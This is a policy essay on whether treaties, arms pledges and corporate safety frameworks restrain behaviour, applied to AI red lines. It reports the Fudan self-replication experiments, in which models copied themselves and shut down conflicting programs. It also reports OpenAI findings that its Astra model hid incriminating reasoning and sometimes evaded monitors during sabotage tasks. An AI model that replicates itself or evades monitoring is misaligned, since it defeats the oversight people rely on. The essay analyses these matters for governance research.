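Oona Hathaway's *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?*, published in 2002, compared 166 countries over nearly forty years in five areas, including genocide, torture and fair trials. Countries that had ratified treaties generally had better records than those that hadn't. But once she controlled for other influences, ratification was quite often associated with a worse record than expected. She suggested that when a treaty isn't enforced, governments can get credit for the position they take, which relieves the pressure on them to change what they do. Her findings give some support to the complaint that red lines provide cover.

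*Human Rights in a Globalizing World* (2005), by Emilie Hafner-Burton and Kiyoteru Tsutsui, analysed government repression from 1976 to 1999. They found that governments often ratified human rights treaties for show, and that repression sometimes got worse afterwards. However, countries with stronger links to international civil society tended to improve. They call this a paradox of empty promises, because a government may sign without meaning it and still give activists a standard to hold it to.

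In *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (2009), Simmons found that human rights treaties had the clearest effects in countries that were neither stable democracies nor stable autocracies. People in stable democracies already have most of the rights in question, and people in harsh autocracies can't safely demand them. Citizens of the countries in between have a reason to use a treaty and some chance of succeeding, particularly where courts are independent enough to rule against the government. An AI red line may therefore have more effect in countries where people can sue or campaign over it, whatever penalties its text provides.

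Some of the discouraging results may also come from how researchers measured abuse. Christopher Fariss argued in *Respect for Human Rights Has Improved Over Time* (2014) that monitors such as Amnesty International had become stricter. They looked in more places and counted more acts as abuses, so a government whose conduct stayed the same would get a worse score. After he corrected for this, countries that had ratified the UN torture convention showed more respect for human rights, not less. Counts of AI incidents could mislead in the same way if a new red line makes people look harder for breaches.

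### The evidence from 224 studies

Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022) tried to synthesize the research on treaties' effects in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*. Hoffman describes the ten-year project for Democracy Without Borders: his team searched 11 databases and screened 24,096 records to find 224 quantitative evaluations of treaties. They combined the results of 82 higher-quality studies. Co-author Mathieu Poirier explained in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?* that only about that many studies reported enough detail to be pooled, and that the analysis covered 53 treaties.

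*Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a brief for policymakers by Poirier and Hoffman, finds that of six policy fields, only trade and finance had treaties that consistently produced the effects their drafters intended. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian matters, maritime affairs and security did not. The brief lists the Convention on the Rights of the Child as the treaty with the most harmful effects, and suggests this may be because repressive governments sign such treaties for diplomatic rewards.

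Hoffman and colleagues also compared treaty arrangements for complaints, oversight, transparency and enforcement. Only enforcement was associated with better results. This fits poorly with the managerial school's heavy emphasis on transparency, and it is probably the strongest statistical evidence for the critics of unenforced red lines.

This depends on what counts as enforcement. YFile, York University's news site, gives financial sanctions and expulsion from treaty bodies as examples of enforcement. But *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, a 2016 plan for what appears to be the same review, also lists "naming and shaming". If public criticism counts, a red line with a credible monitor but no fines might be considered enforced.

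Selection is a problem here as well, and the synthesis can't rule out bias in either direction. Governments may accept penalties mainly where they already expect to comply, which would make enforcement look more effective than it is. If they accept penalties mainly for deep commitments, as Downs and colleagues argue, enforcement would look less effective than it is, because those commitments are harder to keep. The synthesis also found that where treaties did work, they seemed to do so more through socialisation and shared norms than through slow legal processes, which favours defenders of red lines.

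### From treaties to AI red lines

The first question in applying this research to AI is how deep a commitment is. Keeping nuclear launch decisions in human hands would be a shallow commitment for most governments, but a ban on letting systems improve themselves without human approval could be a deep one for a leading developer. If Downs and colleagues are right, the ban on self-improvement needs enforcement much more. Depth is hard to judge because it requires estimating what developers would have done without the red line, and outsiders know little about their plans.

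Most of the treaties in these studies are legally binding, whereas many AI red lines are not. Simmons and Hopkins argue that a treaty puts more of a government's reputation at stake than a policy declaration does, so nonbinding red lines may well do worse than these treaties. There is some direct evidence on one nonbinding instrument, the World Health Organization's code on recruiting health workers from abroad. *Empirically evaluating the WHO global code of practice* reports that, both eleven months and four years after the code's adoption, most of the informants interviewed in four high-income countries saw no significant change in policy because of it. The study is small and relies on people's impressions. Governments may also promise more when they aren't legally bound, so a nonbinding text could contain stronger commitments that are less well kept.

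The inference from governments to companies is even weaker. Much of the case for a propensity to comply rests on ministries, legislatures and foreign offices, which AI developers lack. Developers instead face pressure from customers, investors and employees, and their home governments can turn promises into law. Treaty research provides little evidence on how these pressures compare. Outsiders' scores of how well AI companies have kept their own pledges are more direct evidence.

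Some prohibitions avoid the problem of capacity. Chayes and Chayes point out that any state, however poor, can refrain from testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. Red lines on the use of AI are similar, because a government can decide not to introduce social scoring. Red lines on the behaviour of AI systems are harder to comply with, because developers may be unable to guarantee what their models will do. Penalties would prevent such failures only if developers could respond by building safer systems or holding back the ones they can't make safe.

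The tanker rules suggest a way round part of this difficulty. Governments had little success limiting what crews did far out at sea, but much more regulating equipment that officials could check in port. Registering large training runs, as the scientists at the Beijing meeting proposed, would similarly give regulators something to check before a system did any harm. However, computing power is a much cruder proxy for dangerous behaviour than a ballast tank is for oil pollution, and someone would still need the power to stop a training run, as port authorities can detain a ship.

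## Arms pledges that nobody could verify

Port officials can board an oil tanker, but outsiders need a state's consent to enter its weapons laboratories or missile stores. The closest precedents for many AI red lines are therefore military promises that nobody had a right to check. Some held surprisingly well, and one failed on a huge scale.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

The parties to the Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, undertake "never in any circumstances" to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire biological weapons. The treaty, whose full text is in National Academies Press' *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, and Stockpiling of Bacteriological*, gave them nine months to destroy existing stocks. Its pledge is as absolute as anything in the campaign for AI red lines, but it bans germs and toxins only in types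 and quantities that have no peaceful or protective justification. A laboratory may grow anthrax to test a vaccine, so an outsider who saw the anthrax would still have to determine its purpose.

Outsiders had no right to see it in any case, because the convention does not provide for routine inspections. A government that suspects another can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, and all parties promise to cooperate with any investigation the Council opens. But the Soviet Union, as a permanent member, could veto an investigation of itself.

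The Soviet Union was one of three governments that held the treaty's ratification documents. When it signed, it was beginning a massive expansion of its biological weapons programme, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) page *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. In 1973 it set up an agency, Biopreparat, to run the work. *Biohazard*, the memoir of Alibek, a senior official who defected, describes more than forty sites in Russia and Kazakhstan, with help from the ministries of health and agriculture and the Academy of Sciences. FAS's *Biological Weapons* puts the workforce at 25,000 to 32,000, though other estimates run to 65,000. Roughly half of Biopreparat's staff worked on cures and antidotes, which the treaty allows.

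Other governments suspected the programme long before they could confirm it. An anthrax leak in the city of Sverdlovsk killed at least 64 people in 1979, and in 1984 the United States publicly accused Moscow of breaking the convention. The best evidence came from defectors, first Vladimir Pasechnik in 1989 and then Alibek. Boris Yeltsin, Russia's president, admitted to the programme in April 1992, 17 years after the convention came into force. The U.S. State Department (2025) believes that Russia absorbed the programme instead of dismantling it and is still in violation. Russia's annual declarations report nothing new. Washington has imposed its own sanctions, so Russia has faced some punishment, but nobody has the access needed to settle the dispute.

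The lack of inspections also hurts governments that keep their word, because they can't easily disprove false accusations. In *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, Leitenberg (2014) told Congress that for decades, starting in 1949, Moscow had falsely accused the United States of using biological weapons. In 2022 Russia took a complaint against the United States to the Security Council under the convention. The U.S. State Department, in *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2023), dismisses the complaint as a bad-faith effort to justify the war in Ukraine.

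The United States did give up its biological weapons, but it had announced this in 1969 and decided to destroy its stockpile whether or not a treaty followed, according to the Red Cross overview *The Biological Weapons Convention* (ICRC). Both superpowers therefore fit the critics' argument rather well, since the United States promised what it had already decided to do and the Soviet Union broke its promise. The effect on the other parties is harder to judge. *Biological Weapons Convention*, from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), counts 189 parties and credits the treaty with a strong norm, but nobody knows how many of them would have built such weapons without it.

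Governments did try to add inspectors. The encyclopedia article *Biological Weapons Convention* describes a draft protocol under which an international organisation would have visited declared facilities regularly and investigated suspicious ones. In early 2001 the negotiators still disagreed about export controls and the scope of the visits. That July the United States rejected the draft, arguing that the inspections would not catch cheats and would put biodefence work and companies' secrets at risk, and the talks collapsed. AI developers and defence ministries could raise both objections, with few changes, to inspections of their own work. A yearly exchange of information remains, to which just over 110 of the 186 parties contributed in 2024.

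### Withdrawals without a treaty

On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy its nuclear artillery shells and the warheads of its short-range ground-launched missiles. It would also remove tactical nuclear weapons, those meant for battlefield use, from its ships and attack submarines. Bush would do this whatever Moscow did, but he invited the Soviet president, Mikhail Gorbachev, to take similar steps. Gorbachev announced a comparable list eight days later, which the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, confirmed and extended in January 1992. These pledges, known as the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, were made in speeches, without a treaty, data exchange or inspections.

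Corin, in *Presidential Nuclear Initiatives*, estimates that the two sides withdrew perhaps 17,000 weapons from service, the deepest cut in nuclear arsenals up to then. He cites figures from Joshua Handler of Princeton University, who put the American tactical stockpile at 7,165 in 1991 and 1,670 ten years later. Handler put the Soviet stockpile at between 15,000 and 21,700 in 1991, and the Russian stockpile at 3,590 ten years later. The wide range for 1991 shows how little outsiders knew. Even the American numbers are confusing. Washington pledged to scrap its entire stock of one type of missile warhead, reportedly 850, but later records showed that it had dismantled 1,170.

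The main doubt is about Russia's ground forces, which were supposed to give up all their nuclear warheads. Russia said in 2018 that it had cut its tactical weapons by 75 per cent and moved the rest to central storage. In 2020 the US government concluded that Russia no longer felt bound by the pledge on ground forces, citing a newer short-range missile that can carry a nuclear warhead. A later American report found Russia in compliance with the initiatives, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Cites Arms Control Compliance Concerns*. Since the speeches never precisely defined which weapons they covered or what counted as eliminating them, each side can claim that it kept its word.

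Sceptics think most of these cuts would have happened anyway. Alexei Arbatov, a member of the Russian parliament, said in 1999 that the weapons Moscow gave up were due for retirement. An American military study had already recommended getting rid of nuclear artillery, which was expensive, troublesome and largely obsolete. But the Pentagon's policy staff strongly opposed that recommendation, and Bush's cuts went further than the military chiefs or his national security adviser had proposed. An attempted coup against Gorbachev that August moved Bush to act by raising the fear that Soviet weapons would end up in the wrong hands. Bush's cuts gave Gorbachev political room to make his own. The initiatives probably made the reductions larger and faster, although both governments already had reasons to want them.

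The same approach has resurfaced since New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, ended in February 2026. Liang, Kimball and Flatoff report in *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* on a speech to the Russian parliament promising to hold force levels steady for now if the United States did too. Asked about a reported gentleman's agreement, an American official said he knew of none.

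### The testing moratorium of 1958

In November 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union, then the only nuclear powers, stopped testing nuclear weapons while they negotiated a ban in Geneva. They had no treaty and admitted no inspectors. At the end of 1959 President Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume testing, but promised to give notice first. The Soviet government had said it would not test unless the Western powers did, and it complained when France began testing in 1960. In late August 1961 it announced it would resume, and it exploded a bomb on 1 September. Two months later it set off the largest nuclear explosion ever, of about 50 megatons.

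In 1961 the Americans missed the Soviet preparations for testing, which must have taken months, but once the tests began, everyone could see that the moratorium was over. That visibility had not saved the moratorium, but it let the United States respond with its own test two weeks after the first Soviet one. By contrast, a government that trusted the Soviet signature on the Biological Weapons Convention could have gone on trusting it for many years.

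In 1963 the three governments banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, where they could detect one another's explosions. They left out underground tests because they couldn't agree on inspections. Small underground tests still cause disputes. The U.S. State Department has accused Russia of conducting some since 1996 despite its current moratorium. Liang and colleagues report that two American officials made a similar allegation against China in February 2026.

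### Why the pledges fared differently

| Pledge | Military value of what it ruled out | Could rivals see a breach? | Cost of complying alone | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention | Low to Washington, high to Moscow | Hardly | Low for a nuclear power | Moscow cheated on a huge scale |
| Presidential Nuclear Initiatives | Low for most of the weapons | Partly | Low while long-range weapons remained | Deep cuts, with some doubts |
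| Testing moratorium | High | Yes, for large tests | High if a rival kept testing | Held for almost three years, then ended openly |

Military value seems to matter most, but it depends on who is judging and changes over time. American and Soviet leaders reached opposite conclusions about how useful the same germs were. In 2008 the head of Russia's armed forces described tactical nuclear weapons as a counterweight to NATO's large conventional forces, a use that made them more attractive as Russia's own conventional forces weakened. The parts of the initiatives that lasted best covered weapons that neither side later wanted back.

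Visibility affected how much damage a breach did. It also affects how likely a breach is, since in the repeated game a party needs less patience to keep its word when others would probably catch it cheating. Apart from visibility, pledges differ in how much a country loses by complying alone. The United States gave up biological weapons while the Soviet Union was building them. It could do so because it still had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. It could not so easily have gone without nuclear testing while the Soviet Union developed new warheads.

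These are only three cases, and the politics of the time affected all of them. The initiatives came as the Cold War was ending, and the moratorium collapsed during a crisis over Berlin. The comparison is better for spotting weak pledges than for predicting which ones will hold.

### Human control of nuclear weapons

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024. According to the White House, they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", and Beijing's account contains an equivalent statement. They also agreed on the need to develop military AI prudently and responsibly. They signed no treaty and set up no way to verify compliance.

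Breaking this promise seems to have little military value. Few leaders want to hand their most important decision to software, and keeping a person in charge is little disadvantage even if a rival doesn't do the same. The exception is a government that fears losing its leaders in a surprise attack and wants retaliation to be automatic. The Soviet Union built a partly automated system called Perimeter for roughly that purpose.

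A breach would be almost impossible to detect. Governments guard their nuclear command systems more closely than nearly anything else, and satellite images can't show whether a person or a program approves a launch. Even an inspector who found an officer at the console would have to judge whether that officer was really making the decision. The statement requires little of the parties, like the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, and is hard to verify, like the Biological Weapons Convention. Both governments will probably keep it, but mostly because they have little wish to break it.

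The statement also covers only the final decision. AI could still interpret radar and satellite data, warn of incoming missiles and recommend a response to a president with a few minutes to choose. The president could then comply with the statement and still act on a machine's mistake. The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* lists several ways this could go wrong, including flawed language models and adversaries who tamper with data. It also warns that where conventional and nuclear systems are connected, a cyberattack on the conventional systems could look like an attack on nuclear forces.

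The United States had already promised more on its own than it did in the agreement with Xi. Its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review pledged to keep a human involved in all actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons, and "informing" arguably covers early warning and advice. The agreement therefore added little to US policy, though China's commitment was new. It might reassure each side that the other isn't automating its launches, which could matter in a crisis if either believed it.

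It is unclear whether the current American government regards the statement as its own commitment. Commitments of this sort may not need the Senate's approval, as the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) explains, which also makes them easy for a later president to drop. The Trump administration has pursued some of its aims for reducing nuclear risk through talks among the five permanent members of the Security Council. It also voted against the UN resolution of December 2025 on the same subject, though perhaps only because it objected to the forum. The leaders' meetings of 2026 do not appear to have turned the statement into a treaty or added any means of verification.

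### How states could check AI rules

Advanced AI is easier to monitor than germs in one respect, because training the largest models takes thousands of specialised chips for months. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper that had not been peer reviewed, bases its proposals on this. An inspector would have to confirm that a developer's declared use of its chips was accurate and followed the rules, and that nobody was running an undeclared data centre.

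They describe six largely independent ways to gather evidence. Security features built into chips could record what the chips did. Devices attached to the cables between chips could intercept the data passing through, and sensors could measure power use to check it against the declared work. The other three rely on people: whistleblower protection programmes, interviews with staff, and espionage.

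Verification methods that rely on people need the least preparation. Baker and colleagues are much more cautious about verification hardware, which states could probably get round until much more research has been done. But they admit that whistleblowing depends on how many people know about a breach and how loyal they are. The Soviet biological weapons programme is a discouraging precedent, since it employed tens of thousands of people and ran for well over a decade before a defector gave the West an insider's account. It should be easier to get information out of a private company whose staff can resign and talk to journalists than out of a Soviet agency, but that might not be true of a secret military project.

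Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think physical inspections could also start immediately. Inspectors would visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none were removed. Checking that those chips weren't training a forbidden model is harder, because a developer could spread the work over many sites with, say, 5,000 chips each. One remedy would be to let chips exchange data freely only within small groups of perhaps 128. That would leave enough capacity to answer users' questions but too little to train a large model across groups. Most of the methods surveyed in the paper still need years of research.

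They stress that access can often make up for missing technology. If an inspector can walk into the building, a tamper-proof chip matters less. Relying on access makes verification possible sooner, but it requires governments to accept the kind of intrusion that the United States refused in 2001. Much of the research on special hardware is an attempt to avoid such intrusion by confirming that a rule was followed without revealing the model, the data or the code.

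Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, consider how rivals could trust such hardware when either might have hidden a back door in it. One option is to fit every device with two security processors, one from each bloc, and have it lock if their outputs differ. They would also have inspectors take apart a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in a thousand. If somebody had tampered with n devices, the chance of catching at least one would be

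1 − (1 − 0.001)ⁿ

The chance that sampling detects the cheating is 63 per cent for 1,000 compromised devices, about 10 per cent for 100 and 0.1 per cent for a single device, which may be enough to smuggle a powerful model out. Sampling therefore works much better against large-scale cheating than against a small theft. Aarne and Petrie also propose several other checks, so these figures understate the protection of the whole system.

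### Red lines that would stay hard to check

These methods work best for a limit on the size of training runs, because breaching it takes a great many chips. But Baker and colleagues point out that showing a developer stayed below a limit doesn't prove that the limit made anybody safer. Some dangerous improvements may also come after the main training run and use far less computing power.

Rules about what a model must never do require inspectors to test the model itself. Inspectors would have to confirm that it is the same model the developer is using, and neither side could be able to steal secrets during the test. Scher and Thiergart expect basic tools for this fairly soon but warn that current chips may not be secure against a determined state. They also consider the science of evaluating models too immature to verify many important properties. The Beijing scientists' red line against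 deceiving regulators is especially hard to verify, because a model capable of crossing it might also be capable of passing the test.

Other breaches need too little computing power to attract attention. A criminal could run a model for impersonation or cyberattacks on a few unregistered chips, and Aarne and Petrie accept that their system would probably miss this. They think it could still govern the most powerful models, which matter most for international security. Counting chips would not help with the promise about nuclear launches either, because that promise concerns who has authority over the weapons, and a very small program could be given that authority.

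A government could hide the software behind social scoring, but a system that decides who can travel or borrow money has to affect people's lives to be of any use. Citizens who lose those rights will notice, and where they can speak freely, other governments will hear about it without inspecting any chips.

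## How vague or revisable lines are reinterpreted

A party can sometimes escape a red line without secretly breaking it. It can claim that its conduct doesn't cross the line if the wording is vague, find that it has complied if it judges its own case, or write a new line if it wrote the original. Others can't easily prove a breach in any of these cases, so the fear of being caught, which sustained restraint in the repeated game, has much less effect.

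### Lines without a trigger

Oliver Habryka, who runs an online forum where people discuss AI risk, criticised the Global Call's red lines as vague in a 2025 exchange with Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, one of its lead organisers. Habryka thinks a red line needs a threshold that everyone can recognise, so that crossing it sets off a drastic response. He couldn't find one in the campaign's examples. The line on weapons of mass destruction had arguably been crossed already, governments already used AI for mass surveillance, and people used it to impersonate others. Models were gradually getting better at self-replication tests, with no obvious point at which to stop them.

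Habryka made up three red lines to show how little the campaign's definition rules out. They would ban AI that threatens a substantial share of jobs, AI that spreads inaccurate information and AI that takes water from communities short of it. He thought all three were terrible policies, but he couldn't say what distinguished them from the campaign's examples. He also feared that people had signed the call with very different ideas of what it meant and would quarrel over it later.

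Segerie replied that the organisers had deliberately left out the details because they were unsure about the wording, thought some versions would do harm, and believed that naming a specific line could have made the whole project fail. He accepted that lines on behaviour have grey areas, but argued that a threshold can be arbitrary and still useful. He cited a rule that a nuclear plant must have less than one chance in 10,000 of a catastrophe each year. The limit could have been ten times higher or lower, but engineers know what they have to achieve. He proposed that a treaty state the prohibition and that a technical body set the thresholds and update them as the science improves.

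Segerie is right that a line can work without a natural boundary, as speed limits do. His nuclear example is less helpful, because developers probably can't yet show that a language model meets a comparable standard. His answer also depends on a technical body, which most existing red lines lack. That body could do a lot of good without inspectors or penalties, just by publishing a definition and a standard test. Until some body is responsible for this, each party can pick the definition that suits it.

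### Did AI cross the self-replication line?

One red line has already been disputed in this way. In December 2024, nine months after scientists meeting in Beijing proposed a ban on self-replication, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai announced that two models had crossed the line. *Frontier AI Systems Have Surpassed the Self-Replicating Red Line* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2024) reports tests of a Llama model from Meta and a Qwen model from Alibaba. The researchers put each model inside a program that let it issue commands to the computer storing its files, and told it to replicate itself. A trial succeeded if a separate, working copy of the model was running at the end. The Llama model succeeded in 50 per cent of its ten trials and the Qwen model in 90 per cent. The models often worked around problems, for instance by shutting down other programs that conflicted with the copy. In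 a 2025 follow-up, the group reported the same ability in 11 of 32 systems, some small enough to run on a personal computer.

Sceptics could accept the Fudan results and still dispute the claim. Copying files and starting a program is routine work for software, and computer worms have spread themselves for decades. The Fudan models had access to their own files and didn't have to break out of a secure system, pay for hardware or hide from anyone. The UK's AI Security Institute tested those harder steps in *RepliBench* (2025). Given ten attempts at each task, the best model succeeded more than half the time on 15 of 20 groups of tasks, but on only 9 of the 20 when given the hardest versions. Models could rent computing power from cloud providers but struggled to pass identity checks and to set up copies that would last. The institute concluded that the models of early 2025, which are now well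 out of date, posed no credible threat of self-replication but were improving quickly.

The disagreement was mostly about what the line was. OpenAI had published a much more demanding definition in its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), a set of rules for handling dangerous capabilities. It changed that definition in the *Preparedness Framework* (2025).

| Source of the wording | What the system would have to be able to do | Did the Fudan models do it? |
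|---|---|---|
| IDAIS (2024) | Copy or improve itself without people's express approval and help | Arguably. Nobody helped, but the researchers had told them to |
| *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025) | Replicate without explicit human authorisation | Unclear, for the same reason |
| OpenAI (2023) | Survive profitably and replicate "in the wild" with minimal instruction | No |
| OpenAI (2025) | Survive, replicate, resist shutdown, gain resources and commit crimes that add up to severe harm | No |

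Little seems to have followed from the announcement. Meta and Alibaba had already released both models for anyone to download, so they could not have recalled them. In April 2025 OpenAI moved replication from the capabilities that trigger safeguards to a list of topics for further research, saying its account of the danger was not yet mature enough. There is no sign that the Fudan work influenced this decision. Even the organisers of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* cite a forecast that AI might become able to replicate and spread online as early as late 2025, with a median estimate of 2027. They evidently mean something harder than what the Fudan models did, although they don't clearly say so.

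A technical body of the sort Segerie wants could have settled most of this in advance by saying whether a system would cross the line by copying files, escaping from a secure system or surviving unaided on the internet. It would still have had to decide how early to draw the line. Copying files is easy to test, but so many systems can do it that few developers would respect a ban. Surviving on the internet is much closer to the danger people fear, but by the time a system could do that, it might be too late to respond.

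### OpenAI judges its own case

When Habryka asked for clearer examples, Segerie offered some from OpenAI's framework, including its threshold for dangerous hacking ability. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* also cites that threshold as evidence that companies have begun to put red lines into practice. OpenAI had to apply the threshold to a real model in August 2026.

OpenAI calls its highest level of danger Critical. Under the 2023 framework, a model was Critical in cybersecurity if it could find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity "across all software projects" without human help, or if it could devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. OpenAI promised to develop a model further only if safeguards brought the remaining risk down to the next level, High. It also described a hypothetical case in which staff forecast that a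 model would become Critical in cybersecurity within six months. OpenAI then stops training the model until it has safeguards in place, and outside auditors confirm that they are sufficient, provided that OpenAI can find qualified ones.

The 2025 framework made the threshold easier to reach, because a model now had to find and exploit flaws only in "many hardened real-world critical systems". OpenAI promised to "halt further development" of such a model until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. It also promised that safeguards would sufficiently minimise the risk during development. But it gave examples of safeguards only for the High level and did not define the Critical standard. It expected to update the framework before any model became Critical.

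Readers differed on how much this bound the company. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentary on the rewrite, takes Critical to mean "do not train further". Stein-Perlman, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, thought OpenAI had not yet worked out how to respond to Critical capabilities, and that the framework as a whole "isn't much of a commitment".

OpenAI's 2025 framework also leaves the final decision to the company's leaders, though the board may reverse it. An internal Safety Advisory Group assesses each model and makes recommendations, but the leaders appoint its members and can act without consulting it. Outside evaluators take part when OpenAI thinks a model warrants it and suitable evaluators are available.

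On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had Critical cyber capabilities. OpenAI introduced stricter security controls and paused the work on Astra that didn't meet them. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that some of Astra's training and testing met the new requirements, but a significant number of other tasks were still on hold.

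On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that GPT-6 Astra was Critical, the first model the company had placed at that level. OpenAI also judged Astra's safeguards good enough for release. It limited the most advanced hacking functions to a small group of testers, with wider access for approved defenders to follow. It released the model on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as the most capable model the company had ever broadly deployed.

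### Compliance or reinterpretation?

A defender of OpenAI can point out that it raised the alarm before it was sure, when outsiders had little chance of finding out. It then made real sacrifices, which signing a declaration does not require. It delayed parts of a valuable product, and it estimated that its new monitoring used extra computing power equal to roughly 20 per cent of that used by the work it monitored. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) adds that the company warned customers that the safeguards might interrupt legitimate tasks.

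The framework's wording also supports OpenAI. The company had promised only to halt development until it specified adequate safeguards, not to keep a Critical model off the market. Limiting dangerous functions to trusted users was one of the safeguards it had listed in 2025. To support its decision, OpenAI published test results in which Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests meant to trick it into giving forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59 per cent for its predecessor. In OpenAI's simulation with tempting but forbidden targets, the predecessor tried to reach them in 56 per cent of tests and Astra never did.

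Critics can reply that development never fully halted. OpenAI paused only the activities that fell short of its new controls, while the framework had promised a broader halt. Some of the delay was also unrelated to the threshold, because OpenAI had paused some training over a separate security incident. If announcing new controls counted as specifying safeguards, OpenAI met the condition for resuming work on the same day it raised the alarm, and the promised halt could have ended immediately.

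OpenAI also wrote the missing standard when it already had the model and a reason to release it. By 18 August, it hadn't published the expected update to the framework and was still promising to "evolve" the document. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework as its models approached or crossed the thresholds. Although OpenAI planned for government agencies and safety organisations to test Astra's capabilities, it decided for itself that the safeguards were sufficient. It no longer required the outside audit described in its 2023 hypothetical case.

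Some of OpenAI's findings also make the decision look less clear-cut. OpenAI reported that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor. It was less likely to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning, and it could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers asked it to carry out certain acts of sabotage. OpenAI weighed this alongside evidence that Astra was less likely to break safety restrictions. An independent judge might have agreed with OpenAI's conclusion, but nobody outside the company had the power to decide otherwise.

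OpenAI probably kept to the letter of the 2025 framework, if "halt" is read generously, but not to what many readers thought "Critical" meant. The threshold slowed the release and led OpenAI to add safeguards. But it worked as a condition for going ahead, and a condition that the developer sets and judges for itself is much weaker than a prohibition. By November, OpenAI was selling a tool designed for hacking that had a Critical rating. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that OpenAI released the model to a small group of vetted customers. OpenAI's researchers had used it to find 81 serious flaws in the Firefox browser, which Mozilla had begun to fix, so the restricted release had some value for defence.

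### When the party rewrites the line

A party that can revise its own red line doesn't need to argue about what the old one meant. When OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, it also dropped persuasion from the dangers covered. In 2023 it had classed a model as Critical if it could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported that the company no longer considered mass manipulation and disinformation a critical risk. OpenAI explained that persuasion didn't fit its definition of severe harm, which means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It said it would instead address political manipulation through its rules for users and misuse investigations. The Global Call's workshops agreed on six areas, including mass manipulation, so developers and campaigners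 can evidently disagree about which lines should exist.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, changed a more central promise. In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, it promised to pause training more powerful models whenever it could not put the matching safeguards in place. Version 3.0, in effect from 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

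Anthropic's main reason was that a pause by one developer could make the world less safe. Less careful companies would carry on and set the pace, while the one that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic also found that its tests often couldn't show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, that governments had been slow to act, and that one company couldn't achieve some of the strongest safeguards alone. It replaced the pledge with a promise to publish safety goals and regular reports on risk.

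This is how a party reasons in an assurance game. The original pledge was unconditional, or nearly so, and was easy to keep while no model was close to triggering it. The new policy may be more honest about what Anthropic would do under pressure, and rivals learn more from an honest conditional promise than from an absolute one that nobody expects to last. But rivals in a close race are the ones a red line has to restrain, and the new policy gives them no assurance that Anthropic would stop.

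OpenAI had made a similar exception in 2025. If another developer released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI could lower its own requirements, but only if this didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It would also have to announce the change publicly and remain more protective than the other developer. Stating the exception beforehand lets others see the promise's limits, although OpenAI would again decide whether the conditions were met.

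Google's promise was closer to a true red line. In June 2018, after employees protested against its work on a Pentagon project to analyse drone footage, Google published a list of AI applications it would not pursue. The list included surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms, as well as weapons. Google removed it on 4 February 2025. In a blog post that day, the executives James Manyika and Demis Hassabis described a global competition for AI leadership. They argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments with shared values should work together to support national security, among other aims. The revised principles still commit Google to human oversight and to widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, but they no longer rule out weapons.

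Neither company's change proves that its earlier promise was worthless. Google's pledge lasted more than six years, and the company may have turned down work in that time that it would otherwise have accepted. A company that drops one line may still keep others. The organisers of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* note that in early 2026 Anthropic refused to remove limits on domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons from a $200 million contract with the US Department of War. But a state or rival that had relied on either abandoned promise could not have enforced it.

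### How to tell learning from retreat

Developers have a good answer to the charge that they rewrite lines to escape them. They drew many of these lines before anybody knew what the models would be like, and a rule that nobody may correct will eventually forbid the wrong thing. Under the 2023 wording of its hacking threshold, for example, OpenAI could have argued that Astra was not Critical, since nobody had shown that the model could break into all software. The 2025 revision lowered the threshold, and OpenAI then found that Astra met it. Treaties change too. In 2019 the parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention added the Novichok nerve agents to its list of the most tightly controlled chemicals, a year after an attack with one in Salisbury, England.

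The direction of a change is therefore some evidence of its motive, but not enough to establish it. A developer might tighten one rule to distract from the loss of another, or relax one because research showed the danger was smaller than it had seemed. How a party makes the change is often better evidence.

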